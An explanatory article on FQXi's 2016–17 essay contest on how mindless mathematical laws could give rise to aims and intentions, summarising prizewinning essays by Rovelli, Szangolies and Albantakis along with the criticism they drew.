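# The FQXi essay contest "Wandering Towards a Goal" (2016–17): how mindless laws could give rise to aims and intention

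## The question, the contest and the prizewinners

The Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a US non-profit that supports research on the foundations of physics and cosmology, held the essay contest *Wandering Towards a Goal* from December 2016 to March 2017. The question was "How can mindless mathematical laws give rise to aims and intentions?" Entrants submitted more than 150 essays, and seventeen won prizes. Aguirre, Foster and Merali collected reworked versions of the seventeen in the book *Wandering Towards a Goal* (Springer, 2018).

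"Mindless laws" are mathematical rules that carry one state of the world into the next without reference to any goal. For example, given the positions, velocities and forces at noon, Newton's second law fixes the positions and velocities an instant later. Yet people explain much of what happens by the goal it serves, as when they say that a swallow collects mud to build a nest. FQXi asked entrants how both kinds of explanation can hold in the same world.

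### Physics that looks purposeful

In FQXi's *Competitions*, the institute's own statement of the puzzle, the examples climb from a single particle to intelligent beings. A physicist can work out a particle's motion moment by moment from the forces on it. The same physicist can also take the whole path at once. For each conceivable path between a given start and a given finish, one adds up the kinetic energy minus the potential energy over the time of the journey. The total is the action:

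S = ∫ (½mẋ² − V(x)) dt

The particle follows a path on which S is "extremal", meaning that a slight change to the path leaves S unchanged to first order. This description makes the particle seem to compare routes and choose one, and FQXi wrote of an "attempt" to extremize the action.

A short calculation shows that Newton's law and the action principle pick out the same paths. If we nudge the real path x(t) by a small amount εη(t), where η is zero at both ends, then to first order, after an integration by parts, the action changes by −ε ∫ (mẍ + V′(x)) η dt. This vanishes for every nudge only if mẍ = −V′(x), which is Newton's law. A thrown ball therefore needs no foresight to obey the action principle, because the physicist supplies the end point used in the calculation.

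FQXi's next example was the many-body system, which seems to minimise its energy or maximise its entropy (roughly, the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside). The prizewinning essay *Emergent deterministic systems* (Durham, 2017) helps explain this with two tiny solids, A and B, each with three oscillators, that share six indivisible units of energy. A solid with N oscillators and q units can arrange its energy in (q + N − 1)! / (q!(N − 1)!) ways. If B holds all six units, the pair has 28 possible arrangements. If A holds one unit, the pair has 63, with two it has 90, and with an even split it has 100. As A gains more units, the numbers fall back through 90 and 63 to 28. All 462 arrangements are equally likely, but 280 of them lie within one unit of an even split, so a pair that starts with all its energy in B will probably wander towards the middle.

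With thousands of oscillators, the peak around the even split becomes very narrow, and in a solid of ordinary size, departures from it are too rare to measure. The system therefore appears to head for equilibrium and stay there. Durham says explicitly that this results from combinatorics alone, without intention or any push from an outside environment.

The remaining examples are harder. Living things organise their parts around survival and reproduction, and intelligent ones use many kinds of physical effects to reach goals that they can change at will. A few lines of calculus show that the goal-like description of the particle adds nothing to the mindless one, and counting arrangements shows the same for the two solids. Nobody has a comparable derivation for a swallow, let alone for a person planning a holiday, and the contest was about that gap.

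### Four terms

The essays use several ordinary words in special senses, and much of the disagreement between them comes from these words.

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that reaches the same end state from many different starting points, often around obstacles. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so it meets the first half of the definition, as do Durham's solids. But a piece of card standing in the bowl may stop the marble, whereas a dog will walk round a fence to get to its dinner. Most people would say that the dog has a goal and the marble doesn't, though it is not obvious where to draw the line between them.

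*Intentionality* is a philosopher's term for the property of being about something else. A shopping list has this property because it is about milk and eggs, while the paper itself is not about anything. The term can be confusing because it has no direct connection with intending to do something. For example, a memory of last summer has intentionality but involves no plan.

An *agent* is a system that one can tell apart from its surroundings and that acts on them. This definition is broad enough to include both a cat and a robot vacuum cleaner. The prizewinners disagree about what more an agent needs to have goals of its own.

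The phrase "of its own" depends on the distinction between *extrinsic* and *intrinsic*. Something is extrinsically true of a system if it holds under an outside observer's description. An onlooker may say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, which is a useful way to predict what it will do. A fact is intrinsic if the system's own causal workings fix it, whoever is looking, as when a metal strip inside the thermostat bends as it warms and opens a switch. Everyone agrees that the thermostat's "wanting" is extrinsic. One of the main disputes in the essays is whether the cat's hunger is any different in kind, and what would make it so.

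### How the contest ran

This was FQXi's eighth essay contest since 2008. The Peter and Patricia Gruber Foundation sponsored it, according to FQXi's *How Quantum is Life?*, a page for a later contest that includes a history of the earlier ones. Essays appeared on a public forum, where others could question and score them. Séguin's entry, for instance, has 36 ratings.

The discussions were uneven. In the thread under Jochen Szangolies's essay, which later tied for first prize, one commenter made the serious objection that Szangolies had run two distinct problems together. Most of the others praised the essay or asked about its details, though two used the thread to advertise their own theories of the universe. Another entrant, Peter, whose own essay had received three one-point scores without comment, wondered why Szangolies's score was so low and suspected the same "trolling". Szangolies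 had also noticed a few such votes, but thought little could probably be done about them under the existing voting system.

The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre founded FQXi with the physicist Max Tegmark and presides over its board, according to FQXi's *Our Team*. He is also president and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies such as AI. The institute supported FQXi's 2014 contest, *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, and Galef (2014) wrote in the institute's *November 2014 Newsletter* that the institute had run the contest in partnership with FQXi. *Wandering Towards a Goal* had no such backing, and FQXi posed it as a question about physics.

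### The prizewinners

The results were out by July 2017, when an unsuccessful entrant wrote about them on the blog Synthetic Daisies. FQXi's *Essay Competition Winners* lists three tied first prizes, no second prize, six third prizes, seven fourth prizes and a special prize from the community.

| Prize | Winners and essays |
|---|---|
| First (tied) | Larissa Albantakis, *A Tale of Two Animats*; Carlo Rovelli, *Meaning and Intentionality = Information + Evolution*; Jochen Szangolies, *Von Neumann Minds* |
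| Third | Simon DeDeo, *Origin Gaps and the Eternal Sunshine of the Second-Order Pendulum*; Erik P. Hoel, *Agent Above, Atom Below*; Dean Rickles, *World without World*; Ines Samengo, *The Role of the Observer in Goal-Directed Behavior*; Rick Searle, *From Athena to AI*; Marc Séguin, *Wandering Towards Physics* |
| Fourth | Tommaso Bolognesi, *The Man in a Tailcoat*; Ian Durham, *God's Dice and Einstein's Solids*; Alan M. Kadin, *No Ghost in the Machine*; Sophia Magnusdottir, *I Think, Therefore I Think You Think I Am*; Cristinel Stoica, *The Tablet of the Metalaw*; Sara Imari Walker, *Bio from Bit*; Noson S. Yanofsky, *Finding Structure in Science and Mathematics* |
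| Special community prize | George F. R. Ellis, *Wandering Towards a Goal: The Key Role of Biomolecules* |

The three first-prize essays start from different places. Rovelli, a theorist of quantum gravity, builds meaning from physical correlation and natural selection. Szangolies, whose background is in quantum information, looks for symbols that can read themselves, so that no inner reader is needed. Albantakis works on the causal structure of small networks and asks when a simulated organism has goals from its own point of view. Searle, Kadin and Magnusdottir also write about minds and machines. Hoel, DeDeo, Samengo, Walker and Ellis (with Jonathan Kopel as co-author in the book) write about larger scales of description or the observer who describes.

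The other prizewinners wrote less directly about goals. Rickles, of the University of Sydney, wrote about physics that depends on the observer. In a later note, *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (2022), he finds that observers play a "seemingly essential role" in models of reality. Séguin, who teaches astrophysics in Montréal, turned the contest question around and asked why conscious agents find themselves in a lawful world at all. Séguin proposes "co-emergentism", in which reality consists at bottom of every possible abstract structure, most of it chaos. The proposal relies heavily on the idea that the structures corresponding to conscious agents "resonate" with one another and with stable, regular surroundings.

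Durham used the two solids to make a point about free will. Someone who chooses carrots over broccoli must be able to count on the carrots staying carrots until they reach the plate, so choice needs large-scale processes to be reliable, even if the small-scale ones are random. This gives a condition for having goals but doesn't define a goal. Stoica asked whether chemistry, life and consciousness would all follow from a finished theory of physics or would be partly independent of it. Yanofsky's chapter in the collection compares the laws people find in nature with those they find in mathematics. Bolognesi, another fourth-prize winner, contributed *The Man in a Tailcoat*.

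### What the question takes for granted

Séguin and Rovelli can hardly be answering the same question, and another entrant, Stefan Keppeler, saw why during the contest. Keppeler's essay concluded that mindless laws can give rise to aims, while an entrant named Edwin concluded that mathematics has nothing to do with producing awareness or purpose. Keppeler told Edwin he thought they did not disagree, because they had read "mindless mathematical laws" in different ways.

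On one reading, the laws are parts of our theories. We speak of goals in some theories, such as those of biology, but not in those we call fundamental. Entrants must then show that the two sorts of theory are consistent and find out what happens in going from one to the other. On the other reading, the laws are what the world is made of. Entrants must then first derive matter from mathematics, and goals along with it, or reject the idea that the world is made of laws. Some entrants embraced that idea and arrived at a kind of Platonism, while Edwin rejected it.

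Séguin clearly embraced it. Tegmark, FQXi's co-founder, defends a well-known version of the same view, the "mathematical universe hypothesis". The three first-prize essays all make sense on the more modest reading, which is also easier to investigate, because a biologist and a physicist can agree on whether a bacterium's search for sugar is consistent with chemistry without first settling whether numbers exist.

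Matt Visser, a mathematician at Victoria University of Wellington, doubted that even the modest version was ready for an answer. In the contest essay *From mindless mathematics to thinking meat?*, Visser (2017) criticised the contest's theme. Part of the criticism concerns teleology, the explanation of present events by future ones. Visser knows of one mainstream example in physics, the event horizon of a black hole. Whether an event horizon exists now depends on whether light will ever escape, out to the infinite future, so no experiment of finite length could detect it. Physicists can detect a different boundary, the apparent horizon, by local measurements, and Visser blames decades of confusion on the preference for event horizons. Visser is also wary of "emergence", and accepts only four real cases of it in physics, none of which involves living things: fluids, elastic solids, phase transitions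 and one theory of gravity.

The worry about teleology is the easier one to answer. On a Templeton Foundation page, Maulik Parikh of Arizona State University defines teleology strictly, as requiring that movement towards a future state dictate part of what happens earlier. Hardly anyone in the contest needs teleology in that sense. On the same page, Michael Lachmann of the Santa Fe Institute points out that natural selection lets biologists ask what a feature is for even though all the causes lie in the past. For example, grasshoppers are green because being green helped their ancestors survive.

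Visser's main objection is that aims and intentions imply a conscious mind, and physics has no accepted theory of consciousness or even an agreed set of experiments for investigating it. Quantum mechanics does not solve this problem, because its main interpretations, as Visser reads them, rely on an observer that nobody has properly defined. Visser therefore considers the contest premature. Visser does not want people to stop asking the question, but expects no answer to win wide support among mathematicians and physicists for now.

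Visser's argument depends on the claim that aims imply consciousness, which Visser asserts more than argues for. Most of the prizewinners can reply that they set out to explain something more limited. Rovelli needs only a correlation between an organism and its surroundings that affects whether the organism survives, and a bacterium can have that whether or not it feels anything. Szangolies asks how a pattern can be about something without an inner reader. Physicists can already assess both proposals. The reply that consciousness is a separate question is harder to make for Albantakis, whose essay uses tools from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness.

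The reply doesn't fully explain intention, though, which FQXi asked about as well as aims. Someone who resolves to learn Greek knows what the goal is and could give it up, which involves more than maintaining a useful correlation with the environment. An account of the bacterium may be the first step towards an account of the learner, but Visser would be right to ask for the other steps.

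## How a physical state can be about something

A compass needle has a north pole at one end and a south pole at the other, so anyone who identifies one pole also knows the other. In *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, Rovelli (2016) starts from correlations like this one and asks what turns them into meaning.

### Correlation and survival

Suppose that system A has N_A possible states and system B has N_B. If nothing connects them, the pair has N_A × N_B possible states. Often physics rules some of these out and leaves a smaller number, N_AB. Rovelli defines the *relative information* that A and B have about each other as

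S = log(N_A × N_B) − log N_AB

with logarithms to base 2, so that the answer comes out in bits. For the needle, N_A = N_B = 2. Of the four combinations (NN, NS, SN and SS) only NS and SN can occur, so S = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The term comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, though Rovelli thinks "correlation" would probably be a better name. The formula only counts states, and it makes no reference to anyone who knows anything.

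Correlations in this sense are everywhere. The colour of the light from hot metal depends on the metal's temperature, but hardly anyone would say the glow means something to the metal. Rovelli therefore needs a way to pick out the few correlations that matter, and he borrows one from a talk at a 2016 FQXi conference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert later developed the talk into a full theory in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018).

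A living organism keeps its entropy well below its value at thermal equilibrium, but after death its entropy soon rises to that value. Rovelli treats death as the crossing of a threshold in between, and P is the probability that the organism is past the threshold at some later time. To test a correlation between a variable inside the organism and one outside, he erases it without changing how often each value occurs, by replacing the joint probability p(x, y) with the product p(x)p(y). This gives a new probability of death, P̃. Rovelli calls the difference, M = P̃ − P, the "significance" of the correlation, and if M is not zero, he calls the correlation "directly meaningful".

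Rovelli's example is a bacterium looking for food, though the numbers here are only illustrative. Food is equally likely to be to the left or right, and an inner state, L or R, makes the bacterium swim left or right. The state matches the food's position 90% of the time, and a wrong move kills, so P = 0.1. If the correlation is erased, the bacterium still swims each way half the time, but its direction no longer depends on where the food is, so P̃ = 0.5 and M = 0.4.

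The counting formula would give zero bits here, because all four combinations of state and position sometimes happen. Rovelli's probabilistic version for such cases, which compares the entropy of p(x, y) with that of p(x)p(y), gives about 0.53 bits. Knowing the inner state reduces the uncertainty about the food's position from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits.

M can change a great deal while the correlation stays the same size:

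| Situation | Correlation | P | P̃ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food is scarce; the bacterium usually swims towards it | 0.53 bits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Food is plentiful; no move is fatal | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Food is scarce; the bacterium usually swims away from it | 0.53 bits | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

When food is plentiful, Rovelli still calls the correlation meaningful, but only indirectly, because it could save the bacterium's life in another situation. His wider definition includes any correlation whose loss would make an organism less likely to acquire information that can be meaningful, possibly in a different context. He needs this for human beings, because reading today's newspaper is unlikely to save anyone's life, but it may lead to other information, and so on, until some of it does. But the wider definition is very loose. It is hard to think of a correlation in someone's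 brain that could not be useful one day, so nearly every correlation may count as meaningful.

The bacterium that swims away from food is a harder case, because erasing the correlation would help it. Rovelli's essay is inconsistent about whether such a correlation is meaningful. In the main text, any difference between P and P̃ makes a correlation directly meaningful, but in the diagram's caption only a rise in the probability of death does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss much the same mutant and welcome the negative value, which they interpret as misrepresentation. This fits philosophers' general expectation that anything with meaning can misrepresent the world.

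This interpretation fits badly with their own definition of content. They define the content of an inner state as the probability of each possible state of the surroundings given that inner state, ignoring correlations that don't affect survival. When the mutant is in the state that makes it swim left, the food is on the right nine times out of ten. The state therefore reliably indicates where the food is, and the mutant's fault is that it swims the wrong way. Rovelli has a better candidate for error, the single occasion when a normally useful state is L but the food is on the right. He calls the information "not true" in that case, and accepts that this is a modest notion of truth, based on how well an organism does when it acts on the information.

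Despite the essay's title, the formula for M does not include evolution. A bacterium assembled in a laboratory this morning, with no ancestors, would also score 0.4. Natural selection explains why useful correlations are so common, since bacteria that swam at random left fewer descendants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave history out on purpose because they wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system. They contrast their theory with teleosemantics, a view on which a frog's response to a small black spot is about flies because such responses helped the frog's ancestors to eat. That view does not apply to protocells or synthetic organisms, which natural selection did not shape.

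### Does meaning need a mind?

Krzanowski (2020), in *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, argues that physical information exists whether or not anyone notices it, but has no meaning until a cognitive agent gives it one. On this view, Rovelli stretches the word "meaning" too far. If bacteria have meaningful information, then so do plants, and he thinks this amounts to a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere in nature. He also objects that Rovelli adopts Shannon's whole model of communication between agents along with the formula.

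The complaint about Shannon is weak, because the compass needle has a relative information of 1 bit without any sender or receiver. The complaint about the word is fairer, but Rovelli could say "correlations that matter for survival" and keep his whole argument. Krzanowski also concedes that nobody knows precisely how cognitive agents create meaning, which is close to what FQXi was asking.

Rovelli claims to offer only the "crucial first link" of a chain from physics to the mind, not an explanation of human meaning, and expects brains, language and society to supply the other links. Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, makes the same case with new examples. It replaces the compass needle with two balls on a chain so short that both must lie in the same box. It then compares a cell that moves towards a nutrient with a person who reads about a good restaurant on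 a phone and drives there. The person's behaviour is far more complicated, but in both cases an inner state is correlated with the location of food, and the drive to eat has a long evolutionary history. Rovelli concludes that the two cases differ only in complexity, with "no chasm" between them.

In the 2024 version, Rovelli also settles the case of the mutant by asking whether erasing the correlation would reduce the organism's Darwinian advantage. A harmful correlation fails this test. But the comparison with the restaurant doesn't supply the missing links. The person with the phone can wonder whether the review is honest, or decide to stay in and cook, and Rovelli does not show how to build either ability from correlations that help a cell survive.

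### Counting the meaningful bits

M indicates whether a correlation matters, but not how much of it does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the amount by scrambling as much of the correlation as they can without making the system less viable, then counting the bits that remain. In one of their simulations, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step of where it stands, so it makes no difference which of the three middle places has the food. The agent only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or somewhere in between, which takes about 1.37 bits.

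In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied the idea to something closer to an animal. Their simulated forager crosses a plane, detects food within a radius R, turns towards it, and eats whatever comes within a smaller radius r. They added noise to the forager's sense of direction and measured how long it lived, with 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels. Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a critical level, then fell sharply.

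The critical level of information follows from geometry. A forager that detects food at distance R, and must pass within r of it to eat, will miss if its aim is off by more than the angle whose sine is r/R. If r is half of R, that angle is 30 degrees, and the forager needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, each time it detects food. More precision doesn't help it reach the food. The critical level does not depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it was the same for all four styles of movement that Sowinski and colleagues tried.

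This shows that researchers can calculate the measure for a fairly complicated system. It is weaker evidence that the measure captures meaning, since the programmers decided that food prolongs life and that the sensor steers the forager. Later work hasn't settled whether it does. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses experiments with flow reactors and synthetic cells, but these are still proposals. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the measure to an engineering problem, and counts information as semantic if the system needs it to maintain its existence or achieve its goal. Adding "goal" makes sense for an engineer who already has one in mind, but a definition that includes goals can't explain where goals come from.

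Researchers differ on who decides what counts as survival. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as something that comes from within the system, unlike the utility functions of economics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are more cautious, and state that the scientist chooses how to measure viability, along with the timescale, the starting probabilities, and the boundary between the system and its environment. They suggest that scientists might make some of these choices objectively by looking for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information, but they leave this for future work.

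Eight years later, *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) still starts with a boundary the observer specifies, and leaves later research to check whether the results hold for other plausible boundaries. So for now, the amount of meaningful information in a bacterium is partly extrinsic. Albantakis goes further and argues that correlation is always extrinsic.

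### A symbol that reads itself

If Krzanowski is right that a mind has to assign meaning, what gives meaning to the states of that mind? Szangolies starts from this question. One of his examples is the signal in the steeple of Boston's Old North Church, where one lantern meant that the British were attacking by land and two meant by sea, but only to people who knew the code. If a thought works the same way, as a signal inside the head, then something in the head must know the code. This inner reader (the "homunculus", or little man) will have thoughts of its own, which need another reader, and so on. Because the chain of readers never ends, the lantern never comes to be about anything.

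Rovelli avoids this *homunculus regress* because the bacterium's inner state makes it swim without anything reading that state. Szangolies thinks aboutness takes more. A thermostat's state depends on the temperature, but he denies that it refers to the temperature. At most, he argues, its content is that the thermostat is in whatever state its surroundings have put it in. He wants a symbol that is used as a symbol, but not by a separate user.

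His model comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who faced a similar regress in the theory of reproduction. If an organism could reproduce only by containing a small copy of itself, then the copy would have to contain a smaller copy, and so on. Von Neumann's replicator contains a description instead, and uses it twice:

1. A constructor, U, takes a description T_X of any machine X and builds the machine: U + T_X → X.
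2. A duplicator, D, copies any description without acting on it: D + T_X → T_X.
3. A supervisor, S, runs the constructor and then the duplicator, which produces the machine together with its description: U + D + S + T_X → X + T_X.
4. Call the three parts together N, and give N the description of N itself. The result is N + T_N → N + T_N.

(Only the new items appear to the right of each arrow.) The duplicator copies the description T_N blindly, so T_N does not need to include a description of itself, which stops the regress. One commenter in the contest thread thought this was too complicated, since a robot could simply build another robot and install its own software in it. Szangolies replied that the software controls the robot, so it would have to copy itself, and the original problem would return.

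To get from reproduction to thought, Szangolies imagines an organism whose brain is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to their neighbours' states. Patterns in the grid reproduce by von Neumann's method. What the organism sees or hears alters conditions in the grid, and the patterns that suit those conditions outlast the others. Changes to a description also pass to the next generation. If the description T_N gains an extra part E and becomes T_N′, then N + T_N′ → N′ + T_N′, where N′ is a replicator that includes E. In this way, a pattern could come to carry information about, for example, an apple on the table.

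The winning pattern then steers the body. It already uses its own description to copy itself, and Szangolies proposes that it uses the same description to produce behaviour that suits an apple, which would make the pattern both the symbol and its reader.

### Hoel's objection

Erik Hoel, another prizewinner, liked the proposal as a picture of how brains might work but doubted that it explained reference. Szangolies had described someone who looks into a dark room and mistakes a jacket for a stranger, and had argued that the "stranger" pattern is an error because a pattern that fits the conditions better eventually replaces it. Hoel asked what happens if the person glances in and never comes back. No better pattern ever appears, so nothing seems to make the first one wrong. Hoel also pointed out that two different things in the world might favour the same pattern, and asked which of them it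 would represent.

Szangolies replied that his patterns refer directly to conditions inside the brain and only indirectly to the world outside. Someone who never returns to the room will report a break-in to the police and never discover the mistake, as sometimes happens in real life. If two things produce the same pattern, the person can't tell them apart.

Hoel answered that if meanings are all in the head, the replicators add nothing to the explanation, since one could equally say that learning and evolution fit the brain to the world, and accept the same gaps. Hoel considered the homunculus and reference separate problems, and thought Szangolies had addressed only the first. Szangolies thought they were inseparable, because the homunculus problem arises only when someone tries to explain reference with inner pictures.

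Hoel's argument seems stronger. Removing the inner reader doesn't determine what the symbol is about, and the jacket case shows that Szangolies needs some standard of correctness beyond the patterns that happen to survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert at least offer such a standard. In their simulation, the agent's state is about the food's position, and it is exactly as precise as the agent's survival requires.

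Szangolies also told Peter, another entrant, that he did not know how the brain would select patterns, if it does so at all, or what would decide which pattern fits best. When a different commenter suggested a mechanism, Szangolies thought it might be circular, because anything that can judge how well a pattern matches the world must already represent the world. The same worry applies to his own proposal, which he described to Hoel as a proof of concept, not a theory of real brains.

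### Löb's theorem

In a later paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Szangolies tries to explain how a pattern that represents itself can also represent an apple. In this version, the pattern may build something, such as a successor or a pattern that moves the arm, only if it can prove that doing so will achieve a goal G or at least leave the world much as it was. It can attempt such proofs because it has access to its own description.

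The rule causes trouble when the thing to build is a successor. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the parent must first prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the parent has to prove that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. With □φ standing for "the system can prove φ", the theorem is

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

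By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", then it can prove φ itself. If a system could prove that all its provable statements are true, it could prove this conditional even for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and so could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore use each proof it has found, but it can't prove that everything it can prove is true.

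Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this difficulty in 2013 as part of their work on when an agent is justified in building a successor that may be better than itself. They called it the "Löbian obstacle". Szangolies cites them because the obstacle also applies to his patterns, since each change of mind amounts to building a successor. A parent can avoid the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its child, but then the grandparent needs stronger axioms still, and so on without end. Szangolies recognises this as a new form of the homunculus regress.

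Szangolies also uses Löb's theorem to suggest how a self-referring pattern comes to be about something else. Let p stand for "the pattern builds A" and q for "G comes about, or the world stays much as it was". The rule is then p ↔ □(p → q), which refers to the pattern's own action on both sides. Replacing p with □q on the right gives □(□q → q), which by Löb's theorem is equivalent to □q. So □q satisfies the rule, and a further theorem of the same logic guarantees that p is equivalent to □q. The statement □q refers to the goal and the world, but not to the action.

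However, the result is □q whatever A is, so any connection with apples has to come from G, which the paper assumes. This may work as a theory of aboutness, but it doesn't explain how a system comes to have a goal.

Szangolies still has to stop the regress of ever stronger axioms. He argues that a pattern doesn't have to prove that its successor is sound, because intrinsic properties that no set of axioms can capture determine what the pattern believes and does. ("Intrinsic" here means whatever a thing has beyond its structure and relations, a stronger sense than the one defined earlier.) He identifies these properties with subjective experience. During the contest he had claimed to explain only intentionality, which he kept separate from consciousness. The later paper makes his account depend on consciousness, much as Visser would have predicted, and he holds that no theory could ever explain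 this experience.

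## Whether an artificial agent has goals of its own

Rovelli and Szangolies had to argue largely from imagined cases, because nobody knows the complete inner state of a bacterium or has built a brain out of self-copying patterns. Larissa Albantakis, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used simulated organisms she could know completely. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), she evolved them in a computer and asked whether any had goals.

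### Fifty populations

An animat is a simulated organism with a small network for a brain. These animats lived in a 16-by-36 world whose left and right edges were joined. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat could move one unit sideways at each time step. It had to catch blocks of size 1 ("food") and avoid blocks of size 3 ("danger").

Each brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between. Every element was either on or off and followed a fixed rule. The animat's genes determined these rules and the connections between elements. The first generation had no connections, but even an animat that sat still scored 47%, because some small blocks landed on it and some large ones missed. Animats with higher scores were more likely to reproduce, and random mutations changed the genes from one generation to the next.

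Albantakis ran 50 independent populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them reached a perfect score. Six of the 13 evolved feedback connections, which let elements influence one another in a loop. In a purely feedforward brain, signals travel only from the sensors towards the motors.

Albantakis compares one brain of each kind. An observer can say that either animat is trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. This describes its behaviour perfectly, as expected, since Albantakis wrote the same rule into the selection process. The description is therefore extrinsically true of both animats, and she asks whether anything inside them corresponds to it.

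### Why correlation is not enough

One place to look is the match between the animat's brain and its world. Albantakis considers a measure called representation:

R = H(E:M|S)

E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the brain's inner elements, and S is the state of the sensors. R is the information that E and M share beyond what S already provides at that moment. An inner element that still registers which way a block was moving a moment ago could add to R. A camera's R is zero, however many pixels it has, because it only copies what is in front of it.

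R rises, on average, as animats evolve. But two hidden elements and two motors can hold at most 4 bits, and in a similar task even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits.

Albantakis's main objection, which would apply even if R were large, is that information a researcher can extract from a brain may play no part in what the brain does. The researcher must also choose beforehand which features of the environment to include in E, such as a block's size or direction, so R is meaningful to the researcher but not necessarily to the animat. Rovelli's survival test addresses the causal objection by removing a correlation and checking whether the organism's chances of survival change, but someone still has to choose the variables.

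Albantakis therefore turns to what the elements do to one another. Take a mechanism M, which may be one element or several acting jointly, in state m at time t within a system Z. Its *cause information* and *effect information* are

ci = D(p(z at t−1 | m), p(z at t−1))

ei = D(p(z at t+1 | m), p(z at t+1))

where z is a state of the whole system and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Cause information tells us how much M's present state narrows down the system's previous state, and effect information does the same for the next state.

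An AND gate, for example, switches on only if both its inputs were on. Of the four possible joint states of two inputs, one turns the gate on and the other three leave it off. If we measure D in bits, the "on" state therefore has 2 bits of cause information and the "off" state has about 0.4. The calculation treats all past states as equally likely, as if an experimenter had set the system to each of them in turn. This separates causes from correlations, because two elements that usually switch on together may have no effect on each other.

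None of these quantities refers to blocks. Albantakis argues that any goal the system has for itself must lie in this set of constraints, because "if there is no mechanism for it, it does not matter to the system".

### A brain within the brain

The goal also has to matter to a single system. To decide whether such a system exists, Albantakis uses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not just functional, integration. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the information lost when one divides a system into parts in the way that loses the least.

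In a chain A → B → C, neither B nor C affects A, so a cut that removes only their influence on A changes nothing, and Φ = 0. The same is true of any feedforward network, however clever its behaviour. If A and B affect each other, a cut in either direction can change something, so Φ can be greater than zero.

This reasoning also excludes the sensors, which receive nothing from the rest of the brain, and the motors, which send nothing back to it. In the feedback animat, this leaves two hidden elements that constrain each other and form a tiny unit with its own causal border. The feedforward animat has no such unit, and any border drawn inside it would be arbitrary.

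Integration made no obvious difference to success in the simple task. A harder task required more memory, because the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. In that task, the same type of animat evolved more integrated brains, with higher Φ and more mechanisms. Albantakis attributes this to integrated networks needing fewer elements or connections than feedforward ones to do the same job.

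Simon DeDeo, another prizewinner, wondered during the contest whether the extra complexity simply came from a more complicated environment. He suggested having animats play the prisoner's dilemma, whose very simple rules can still produce complex behaviour. Albantakis had not yet measured Φ in such games.

Albantakis concludes that integration is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have goals of its own, and that the animats are still a long way from having any. The pair of hidden elements has at most three mechanisms (each element alone and the two together), which she thinks could at best specify something like "same" or "different". Intrinsic goals would take an enormous number of mechanisms, and she leaves open how they would have to fit together.

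Having goals is therefore separate from being conscious, even within the theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) accepts that a complete theory must attribute consciousness to any system that meets its conditions, however simple. By that standard, the pair of hidden elements could be minimally conscious without having any goals.

### Goals in the eye of the observer

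According to Albantakis, both animats seem to want something because people benefit from seeing goals behind movement. An antelope running away, for example, may be fleeing a lion. People have also long seen intentions behind events in general, and *From Athena to AI* (Searle, 2018) begins with a story about Greeks who had started to doubt that the gods controlled human fates.

Alan Kadin's *No Ghost in the Machine* argues that even human intentionality is an illusion, produced by evolved neural networks in the brain that recognise a self and other agents and fit them into a causal story. The illusion helps people make quick decisions in a complicated world. If Kadin is right, an engineer could presumably give a machine the same illusion, and it would make little sense to ask whether the machine's goals were really its own. But commenters in the contest questioned the word "illusion". If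 seeing oneself as having intentions speeds up decisions, it has real effects, and it is not clear what is illusory about it.

### The unfolding argument

If both animats do the task perfectly, no test of their performance can confirm that only one of them is a unified system. In 2019, Doerig and colleagues turned this into the *unfolding argument*, a general objection to integrated information theory and similar theories.

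Suppose an element switches on when a light flashes and then keeps itself on through a feedback loop. For a task that lasts 36 steps, an engineer can replace the loop with a chain of 36 elements that pass the signal along, each connected to the output. The new network behaves the same way throughout the task, but its Φ is zero. With enough extra elements, this method works for any feedback network over a fixed number of steps. If the original network's output includes a report that it is conscious, the new network's output includes the same report.

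Kleiner and Hoel generalised the objection in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Albantakis summarises their argument as follows. If someone could replace a conscious system's mechanisms with others that make it unconscious, without changing its outward responses, then the original mechanisms can't be necessary to explain the evidence about consciousness.

She replies that there is evidence besides outward responses. Healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and the replacement system would lack this check. Integrated information theorists therefore want to test the theory on people first and apply it to machines only as far as those tests justify.

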